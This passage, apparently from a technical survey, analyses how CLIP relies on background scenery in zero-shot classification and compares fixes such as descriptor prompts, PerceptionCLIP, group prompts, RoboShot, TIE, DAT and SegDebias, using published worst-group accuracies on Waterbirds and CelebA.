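A beak descriptor can make CLIP rely less on scenery only if its score depends on the beak. Pratt and colleagues found a link between the parts a description mentions and the parts that affect the decision, but they did not test false descriptions.

Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, made such a comparison from the text side. They kept the correct class name and compared a descriptor of that class ("a bird with a red beak") with one from another class ("a bird with blue wheels"). The table shows how far the cosine similarity fell with the other class's descriptor, in hundredths. The last column gives the average fall when they instead replaced the class name with a wrong one.

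| Dataset | Wrong descriptor | Wrong class name |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech (common objects) | 0.79 | 9.04 |
| Pets | 0.09 | 10.18 |
| Aircraft | 0.02 | 4.16 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Textures | 0.52 | 3.40 |
| Flowers | −0.10 | 7.69 |
| Mean | 0.23 | 5.91 |

Nearly all of the descriptor effect comes from the object and texture datasets. On the other four datasets, a wrong descriptor lowered the similarity by only 0.02 on average, and on flowers it raised the similarity. The score for a phrase about a red beak can hardly depend on seeing the beak if a phrase about something else scores about the same.

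The comparison exaggerates the contrast, though. The last column averages over all wrong names, most of which are very unlike the right one, but a classification usually depends on a small lead over the closest competing class. A fall of 0.23 is a drop of 0.0023 in cosine similarity, which could decide a close case. Descriptors from another class may also be true of the picture, especially for pets and flowers, where many classes share a shape or colour.

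Xue and colleagues conclude that CLIP attends to the whole picture and neglects its parts, and they try to correct this by cropping. Their method takes random crops covering 10% to 75% of the image and matches them with the descriptors so that the total similarity of the matched pairs is as high as possible. This might help CLIP match "a red beak" to a crop of the head. But every crop has the same weight in the matching, so a crop that shows only the lake counts as much as one that shows the head, and the method has no built-in way to keep the scenery from affecting the result.

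Sammani and Deligiannis had a related problem when they marked object parts in the image and looked for the best-fitting descriptor for each. CLIP often gave the same descriptor to many parts, so they added a matching step that spreads the descriptors over the parts. Their explanations therefore look more specific than CLIP's raw scores.

Heat maps give rougher evidence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* includes maps of which image regions mattered to pretrained CLIP on Waterbirds, and in some examples these regions do not overlap with the bird. The examples are selected, and they show only that CLIP can use the background. They do not show whether descriptors would move the highlighted region to the beak.

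Penzel and Denzler (2025) ran a more direct test by changing the object itself. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, they photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus rotating on a turntable, then used CLIP ViT-B/32 to measure the photographs' similarity to ten text descriptions. Similarity to the correct class was highest when the toy was side-on to the camera and lowest when it faced towards or away from it, and the scores for the different descriptions rose and fell together.

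If each descriptor tracked a different part, some of the curves would probably separate, since a trunk and a tail aren't equally visible from the front. But the experiment wasn't designed to test parts, and turning the animal changes its whole outline. Testing whether descriptors track parts would require hiding one part at a time and checking whether its descriptor's score falls more than the other scores, which none of these experiments does.

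### Why shifted ImageNet sets don't answer the question

The shifted versions of ImageNet, on which some researchers treat accuracy as a sign of robustness, change many things at once and don't systematically pair each class with the wrong scenery. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R change the style, and a line drawing often has no background at all. A classifier that relied heavily on water would lose that cue on a plain white page, but the page wouldn't push it towards the wrong class, as a lake behind a sparrow would. ImageNetV2 consists of new photographs collected in much the same way as the old ones, so the usual scenery can still help.

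The random strings that Roth and colleagues tested raised accuracy on three of these datasets, but on Waterbirds such strings did worse than the plain prompt with three of four backbones.

CLIP's general robustness does not imply robustness to backgrounds. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) uses ImageNet-X, a set of ImageNet images labelled for ten visual factors, such as pose, background and size. For each factor, the study compares a model's accuracy on images with that label to the accuracy predicted from its overall accuracy. By this measure, CLIP models were generally more robust than other ImageNet models on six factors (subcategory, colour, shape, texture, smaller objects and larger objects), but not on background.

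Reliance on a cue can also change a lot while overall accuracy barely moves. Lee and colleagues used their own descriptions to identify 31 ImageNet classes where a classifier depended on a cue, such as a pond for terrapins or a car for sliding doors. In their example, the classifier was wrong on every picture of a sliding door on a car, because the training images mostly showed doors in buildings. They then retrained its last layer to do equally well on pictures with and without each cue. Average accuracy on the harder pictures rose from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

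## Whether naming the background in the prompt works better

The descriptors tested so far describe the object and differ from class to class. An and colleagues instead propose naming the misleading cue in the prompt, in the same words for every class. They take the idea from human vision. Someone who sees an upside-down photograph notices that it is upside down and allows for that when working out what it shows. Similarly, a classifier could first infer that a bird is in a forest and then choose between "a photo of a waterbird, on land" and "a photo of a landbird, on land". An and colleagues suspect that CLIP relies less on the scenery when both prompts mention it.

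### Inferring the setting, then the class

Their method, PerceptionCLIP, starts from a list of context words, such as "on land" and "on water". Let $S(c,z)$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt that joins class $c$ to context $z$, multiplied by 100, as CLIP does before it turns similarities into probabilities. The first step estimates how likely each context is for the image $x$:

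$$\hat p(z\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{c} e^{S(c,z)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'}\sum_{c} e^{S(c,z')/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the method trusts this estimate, and a larger $\tau$ makes the weights of the contexts more equal. The second step computes the class probabilities within each context and averages them with those weights:

$$\hat c(x)=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{z}\hat p(z\mid x)\,\frac{e^{S(c,z)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{S(c',z)}}.$$

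If a context has several wordings, PerceptionCLIP averages their text embeddings and rescales the result to length one.

Take a photograph of a gull in a forest, with invented scores.

| Context words | Waterbird | Landbird |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| "on land" | 27.2 | 26.8 |
| "on water" | 25.4 | 25.6 |

The plain prompts wrongly give "landbird". With $\tau=1$, the first step gives "on land" a weight of 0.82 and "on water" a weight of 0.18. The probability of "waterbird" is 0.60 given "on land" and 0.45 given "on water". The weighted average is $0.82\times0.60+0.18\times0.45=0.57$, so PerceptionCLIP predicts "waterbird". With $\tau=5$, the weights are 0.57 and 0.43, and the probability of "waterbird" is 0.54.

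The answer changes only because "on land" raised the waterbird's score by 2.2 and the landbird's by 1.2. If it had raised both by the same amount, the landbird would have kept its lead of 0.6. Context words that all classes share cancel out, as shared random strings do, except where they interact with the class name. Such an interaction may arise here because "landbird" already implies land, so "on land" changes its embedding less than that of "waterbird". An and colleagues found a pattern of this kind on altered ImageNet photographs. Adding the true context raised the similarity of both the right class and its closest rivals, but it raised the right class more.

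### The control with altered photographs

To test whether the content of the context words matters, An and colleagues altered ImageNet's test images in thirteen ways, such as turning them upside down, inverting their colours or adding fog. For each alteration, they compared the plain prompt with prompts that named the true condition ("upside-down"), named a false one ("upright") or included a random string ("iaYo5n0Dli7"). They also tried prompts that named the condition CLIP inferred.

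| Words added to the class prompt | Average gain over the plain prompt |
|---|---|
| True condition | 1.16 points |
| False condition | 0.57 points |
| Random string | 0.64 points |
| Condition inferred by CLIP | 1.17 points |

A false or meaningless phrase gives about half of the gain, so the content of the phrase accounts for 0.5 to 0.6 points. The rest comes from having extra text at all. Much of this remainder is probably due to averaging, because each enlarged prompt is an average over three wordings, one of which is the plain prompt.

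The content of the description has a small but consistent effect. The true description did better than the false one on all thirteen alterations and better than the random string on all but brightened images, where the random string gained 1.23 points and the true description 0.60. When the researchers combined two alterations, the random string came closer to the true description, gaining 1.44 points against 1.88 for one pair and 0.70 against 0.80 for the other.

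None of these alterations is a spurious cue, because none is correlated with the class. Hens, for example, are no more likely than ducks to appear upside down. The control shows that CLIP uses context words, but it can't show that those words make CLIP rely less on a cue that is correlated with the class.

The same comparison favours context words more on unaltered datasets. With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the plain prompt scored 66.72%, the 80 hand-written templates 68.32%, PerceptionCLIP 68.80%, and a version of PerceptionCLIP with random strings in place of the context words 67.59%. On six specialised datasets, An and colleagues started from a template that names the domain, such as "a type of flower". Adding context words raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average, while adding random strings left the average unchanged. Some of these contexts, such as the species for pets and the cuisine for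 food, resemble Roth and colleagues' broad concepts, so part of the gain may come from clarifying class names. An and colleagues report each result at the temperature that worked best on that dataset, which slightly overstates the method's accuracy.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

For Waterbirds, An and colleagues first used only "on land" and "on water", then added nine more settings, including "in forest", "on beach", "on a branch" and "with flowers". For CelebA, they first named gender, then added age and race. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

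| Dataset and context words | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, none | 16.07% | 47.28% | 26.79% | 44.64% |
| Waterbirds, land or water | 16.07% | 66.07% | 16.07% | 44.94% |
| Waterbirds, eleven settings | 35.71% | 60.33% | 41.07% | 61.12% |
| CelebA, none | 73.87% | 75.82% | 62.01% | 77.36% |
| CelebA, gender | 80.44% | 76.70% | 65.13% | 74.31% |
| CelebA, gender and age | 84.98% | 78.06% | 65.52% | 79.06% |
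| CelebA, gender, age and race | 82.51% | 75.94% | 69.18% | 80.84% |

On Waterbirds, naming only the cue ("on land" or "on water") helped one backbone, hurt another and barely affected the other two. The longer list raised worst-group accuracy by 13 to 20 points on all four, though average accuracy with ViT-B/32 fell from 87.34% to 78.60%. Liu and Lu report similar results for prompts with background words, within about four points on every backbone.

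The longer list may help because it describes the pictures better, since all the land scenes in Waterbirds are forests. It also gives CLIP more prompts to combine, which could help by itself. An and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't test accuracy with random strings on Waterbirds. But WaffleCLIP's random strings mostly did worse than the plain prompt on that dataset, so combining more prompts probably isn't the whole explanation.

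On CelebA, naming gender in the prompt helped three backbones and hurt ViT-L/14. Adding age then helped all four, although age isn't the cue the test measures. Some of the gain on CelebA therefore has little to do with naming the cue.

An and colleagues probably scored the training images, which include only 56 waterbirds on land. If so, the rise in worst-group accuracy from 16.07% to 35.71% with ResNet-50 amounts to eleven more birds classified correctly. With ViT-L/14, waterbirds on land were the weakest group under plain prompts. With context words, the worst-group accuracies of 44.94% and 61.12% match 475 and 646 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water. (The only other group that could produce these percentages is landbirds on land, which is so large that the average would be far below the reported 86% to 88%.) So with context words, waterbirds on land did at least as well as waterbirds on water.

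This is better evidence than a rise in worst-group accuracy alone. If the prompts had only made CLIP more likely to answer "waterbird", it would still classify waterbirds more accurately on water than on land. The water seems to have stopped helping, so the influence of the background probably changed, though 56 birds are too few to measure the change well. The prompts may even have overcorrected, since CLIP called 55% of the waterbirds on water "landbird" with two contexts and 39% with eleven.

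### What the heat maps add

An and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which maps how strongly each image region influences a class's score. For each Waterbirds test image, they averaged the map's values inside and outside the bird's outline, then calculated the inside average as a share of the two averages' sum. With ViT-B/32, this share was 62.8% with the plain prompt, 66.3% when the prompts named the true background, 62.6% with a false background, and 62.3% with a random string.

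In this test, unlike the one with altered photographs, only the true words had any effect, so averaging is an unlikely explanation. But the background's share fell only from 37.2% to 33.7%. The researchers also supplied the true background, whereas PerceptionCLIP has to infer it, and a wrong guess would have removed the benefit. A heat map also can't show whether the predicted class would stay the same on another background.

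### One prompt for each class and background

A simpler approach is to write one prompt, called a group prompt, for each combination of class and background, such as "a photo of a waterbird on land". Waterbirds then has four prompts instead of two. Published results for group prompts differ widely. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Source of the figures | Model | Plain prompts | Group prompts |
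|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, from Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 55.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 54.2% | 46.4% |
| Lee and colleagues, from Adila and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 26.5% | 25.4% |

The two ViT-L/14 baselines differ by less than a point, but the results for group prompts differ by 15 points, or about 96 of the 642 birds in such a test group. The difference must therefore come from the group prompts, either their wording or the rule that combines their scores. Results also conflict on CelebA, where group prompts lowered ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to 68.9% in Lee and colleagues' table but raised it from 27.0% to 66.9% in Zhu and colleagues'. That gain reflects the weakness of the plain prompts more than the effect of naming gender.

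Group prompts and PerceptionCLIP can use the same texts, but they turn the scores into a class differently. The natural rule for group prompts is to choose the class of the highest-scoring prompt. PerceptionCLIP would do the same if its temperature $\tau$ shrank towards zero, because all the weight would go to the context of the highest-scoring prompt, and the class with the higher score in that context would win. PerceptionCLIP actually uses a temperature of 1 or more, so every context keeps some influence.

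For example, suppose a photograph of a sparrow on a lake has these invented scores.

| Context words | Waterbird | Landbird |
|---|---|---|
| "on land" | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| "on water" | 26.1 | 26.0 |

The prompt "waterbird, on water" scores highest, so group prompts give the wrong class. PerceptionCLIP with $\tau=1$ gives "landbird" a probability of 0.56, because "landbird" fits fairly well in both contexts and the method counts both. A single prompt that matches the scenery and scores slightly too high can decide the answer with group prompts, but less easily with PerceptionCLIP.

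*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* lists both methods in one table, so they share a baseline. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 31.9% with plain prompts, 10.4% with group prompts and 54.1% with PerceptionCLIP. With ViT-B/32, the three figures were 41.4%, 43.5% and 59.8%. (The 10.4% is probably not an independent confirmation of the figure from Adila and colleagues, since the two agree to the first decimal.)

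PerceptionCLIP's advantage doesn't extend to every dataset. On FMoW, which has 62 classes of satellite images, the plain prompt scored 18.1% in the worst group, PerceptionCLIP 12.6% and group prompts 8.8%. On chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, PerceptionCLIP gained four points and group prompts lost 17, but the figures suggest that the worst group had about 29 images, so a single image changes the score by more than three points.

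Naming the cue in the prompt also requires knowing what the cue is. For EuroSAT, An and colleagues had GPT-4 propose contexts from 200 captions of similar images. Its list, which included image sources such as "Google Maps", raised accuracy from 51.44% to 59.20%, about as much as their own list did. They add that GPT-4's suggestions are not always appropriate. Writing descriptors doesn't require this knowledge, because the language model needs only the class name.

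### RoboShot

RoboShot, by Adila and colleagues, uses a language model to identify the cue and then changes the image embedding instead of the prompt. Given a description of the task, the language model lists traits that should help the classification and traits that could mislead it. For birds, a helpful trait might concern the feet and a misleading one the habitat. CLIP's text encoder turns these traits into directions in the embedding space. RoboShot then removes the image embedding's component along each misleading direction and strengthens its component along each helpful one.

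With one harmful direction $v$ and one helpful direction $u$, both of length one and at right angles to each other, the new embedding is

$$f'(x)=f(x)-\big(f(x)\cdot v\big)v+\big(f(x)\cdot u\big)u .$$

The score for a class vector $w$ is then

$$f'(x)\cdot w=f(x)\cdot\big(w-(v\cdot w)\,v+(u\cdot w)\,u\big).$$

So changing every image in this way has the same effect on the predictions as changing the class vectors once and leaving the images alone. RoboShot is therefore closer to rewording the prompts than it seems. But if the difference between a lake and a forest lies exactly along $v$, RoboShot stops the change of scenery from affecting the score of any class, which rewording can't easily do. This depends on the language model naming the right trait and on the text direction for "water" matching the change that real water makes in an image embedding.

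The results that Lee and colleagues copied from Adila and colleagues show both gains and losses. Each cell gives the figure for the plain prompt first, then the figure for RoboShot.

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% → 45.2% | 88.7% → 79.9% | 74.3% → 82.6% | 80.6% → 85.5% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% → 41.0% | 72.0% → 50.9% | 77.2% → 83.4% | 81.8% → 86.3% |
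| AltCLIP | 35.8% → 54.8% | 90.1% → 78.5% | 79.7% → 77.2% | 82.3% → 86.0% |

ALIGN and AltCLIP are other image-text models. Worst-group accuracy rose in four of the six cases, by 6 to 19 points. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 9 to 21 points. Both measures fell for ALIGN on Waterbirds, and its average of 50.9% is about what guessing between two classes would give. RoboShot's helpful traits resemble descriptors, but these results don't show whether true descriptions reduce reliance on the background, because they combine the effects of adding helpful traits and removing harmful ones.

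### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods do more than change the prompt. TIE, which Lu and colleagues published in 2025, shifts the image embedding along directions computed from prompts that describe the spurious cue. It assumes that the true background of each test image is known, but a variant, TIE*, has CLIP infer the background.

DAT (Density-Aware Translation), from 2026, compares the image with labelled reference images as well as with text. For each combination of class and background it has a group prompt and a set of reference embeddings. It divides the prompt's score $s$ by a power of a density measure $D$,

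$$\tilde s=\frac{s}{D^{\lambda}},$$

where $D$ is near 1 if the image lies as close to the reference images as they lie to one another, and larger if it lies farther away. The final class depends on the highest of these corrected scores and on their average for each class. A variant, DAT*, sorts the reference images by the background that CLIP infers, but still uses their class labels.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, all from the paper that introduced DAT.

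| Method | What it uses besides the class names | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Nothing | 41.4% | 31.9% |
| PerceptionCLIP | A list of possible backgrounds | 59.8% | 54.1% |
| RoboShot | Traits from a language model | 54.4% | 45.2% |
| TIE* | A list of possible backgrounds | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| TIE | The true background of each test image | 71.4% | 78.8% |
| DAT* | Labelled images and a list of backgrounds | 64.0% | 79.8% |
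| DAT | Images labelled with class and background | 75.1% | 83.3% |

With ViT-B/32, context words alone gained 18 points, more than RoboShot and almost as much as TIE*. With ViT-L/14, they gained 22 points, compared with 30 for TIE*. TIE and DAT gained much more, but those gains depend on information that a user with only class names and a guess about the cue doesn't have. TIE loses 10 to 17 points when CLIP's guess replaces the true background.

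DAT's paper calls the method zero-shot because it trains nothing, but the labelled reference images can easily outweigh the text. On Waterbirds, DAT uses $\lambda=10$ and 56 reference images per group, enough to include every training image of a waterbird on land. At that $\lambda$, a 1% rise in $D$ lowers a score by almost 10%, whereas the cosines of competing prompts usually differ by only a few per cent. DAT is therefore more fairly compared with classifiers trained on labelled images. Zhu and colleagues trained one on ViT-L/14 embeddings without background labels and reached 87.2% in the worst group.

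*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) alters the picture itself. One model locates the bird and another outlines it. The method then adjusts the rest of the picture until that part is equally similar to the prompts for "waterbird" and "landbird", and restores the bird before CLIP classifies the result. The user has to name the object but doesn't need to know the cue. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.3% to 71.6%, and average accuracy rose from 84.4% to 88.2%. On the smaller backbones, worst-group accuracy rose less, from 41.5% to 50.2% with ViT-B/32 and from 25.8% to 36.4% with ViT-B/16, and average accuracy fell by 8 and 5 points respectively. With ViT-B/32, PerceptionCLIP raised worst-group accuracy by about twice as much from nearly the same baseline.

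In another test, Wu and Cai gave CLIP only the bird, without the rest of the picture, and worst-group accuracy was still only 56.5%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the odd look of a cut-out bird, since filling the surroundings with noise lowered accuracy to 33.9%. But some probably come from the class names. If "landbird" scores too high for birds in general, neither removing nor naming the lake or forest will correct it.

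Another way to remove the cue is to edit the image embedding. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, split CLIP's image embeddings into concepts, remove those that represent backgrounds, and report a 22.6% increase in worst-group accuracy on a dataset with a spurious cue. The method assumes that object and background occupy different directions, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* offers some support for that assumption. The researchers pasted objects onto scenes and compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. The average cosine similarity was about 0.8 for CLIP and 0.9 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for networks trained on class labels. Part of that similarity may arise only because all natural images lie in a narrow cone of the embedding space.

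The same study shows that a newer encoder doesn't solve the problem. Without correction, SigLIP 2 reached 50.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and a CLIP model with the same backbone size reached 51.3%. Worst-group accuracy exceeded 90% only after the researchers retrained the image encoder to give an object the same embedding on many backgrounds, then trained a linear classifier on its embeddings.
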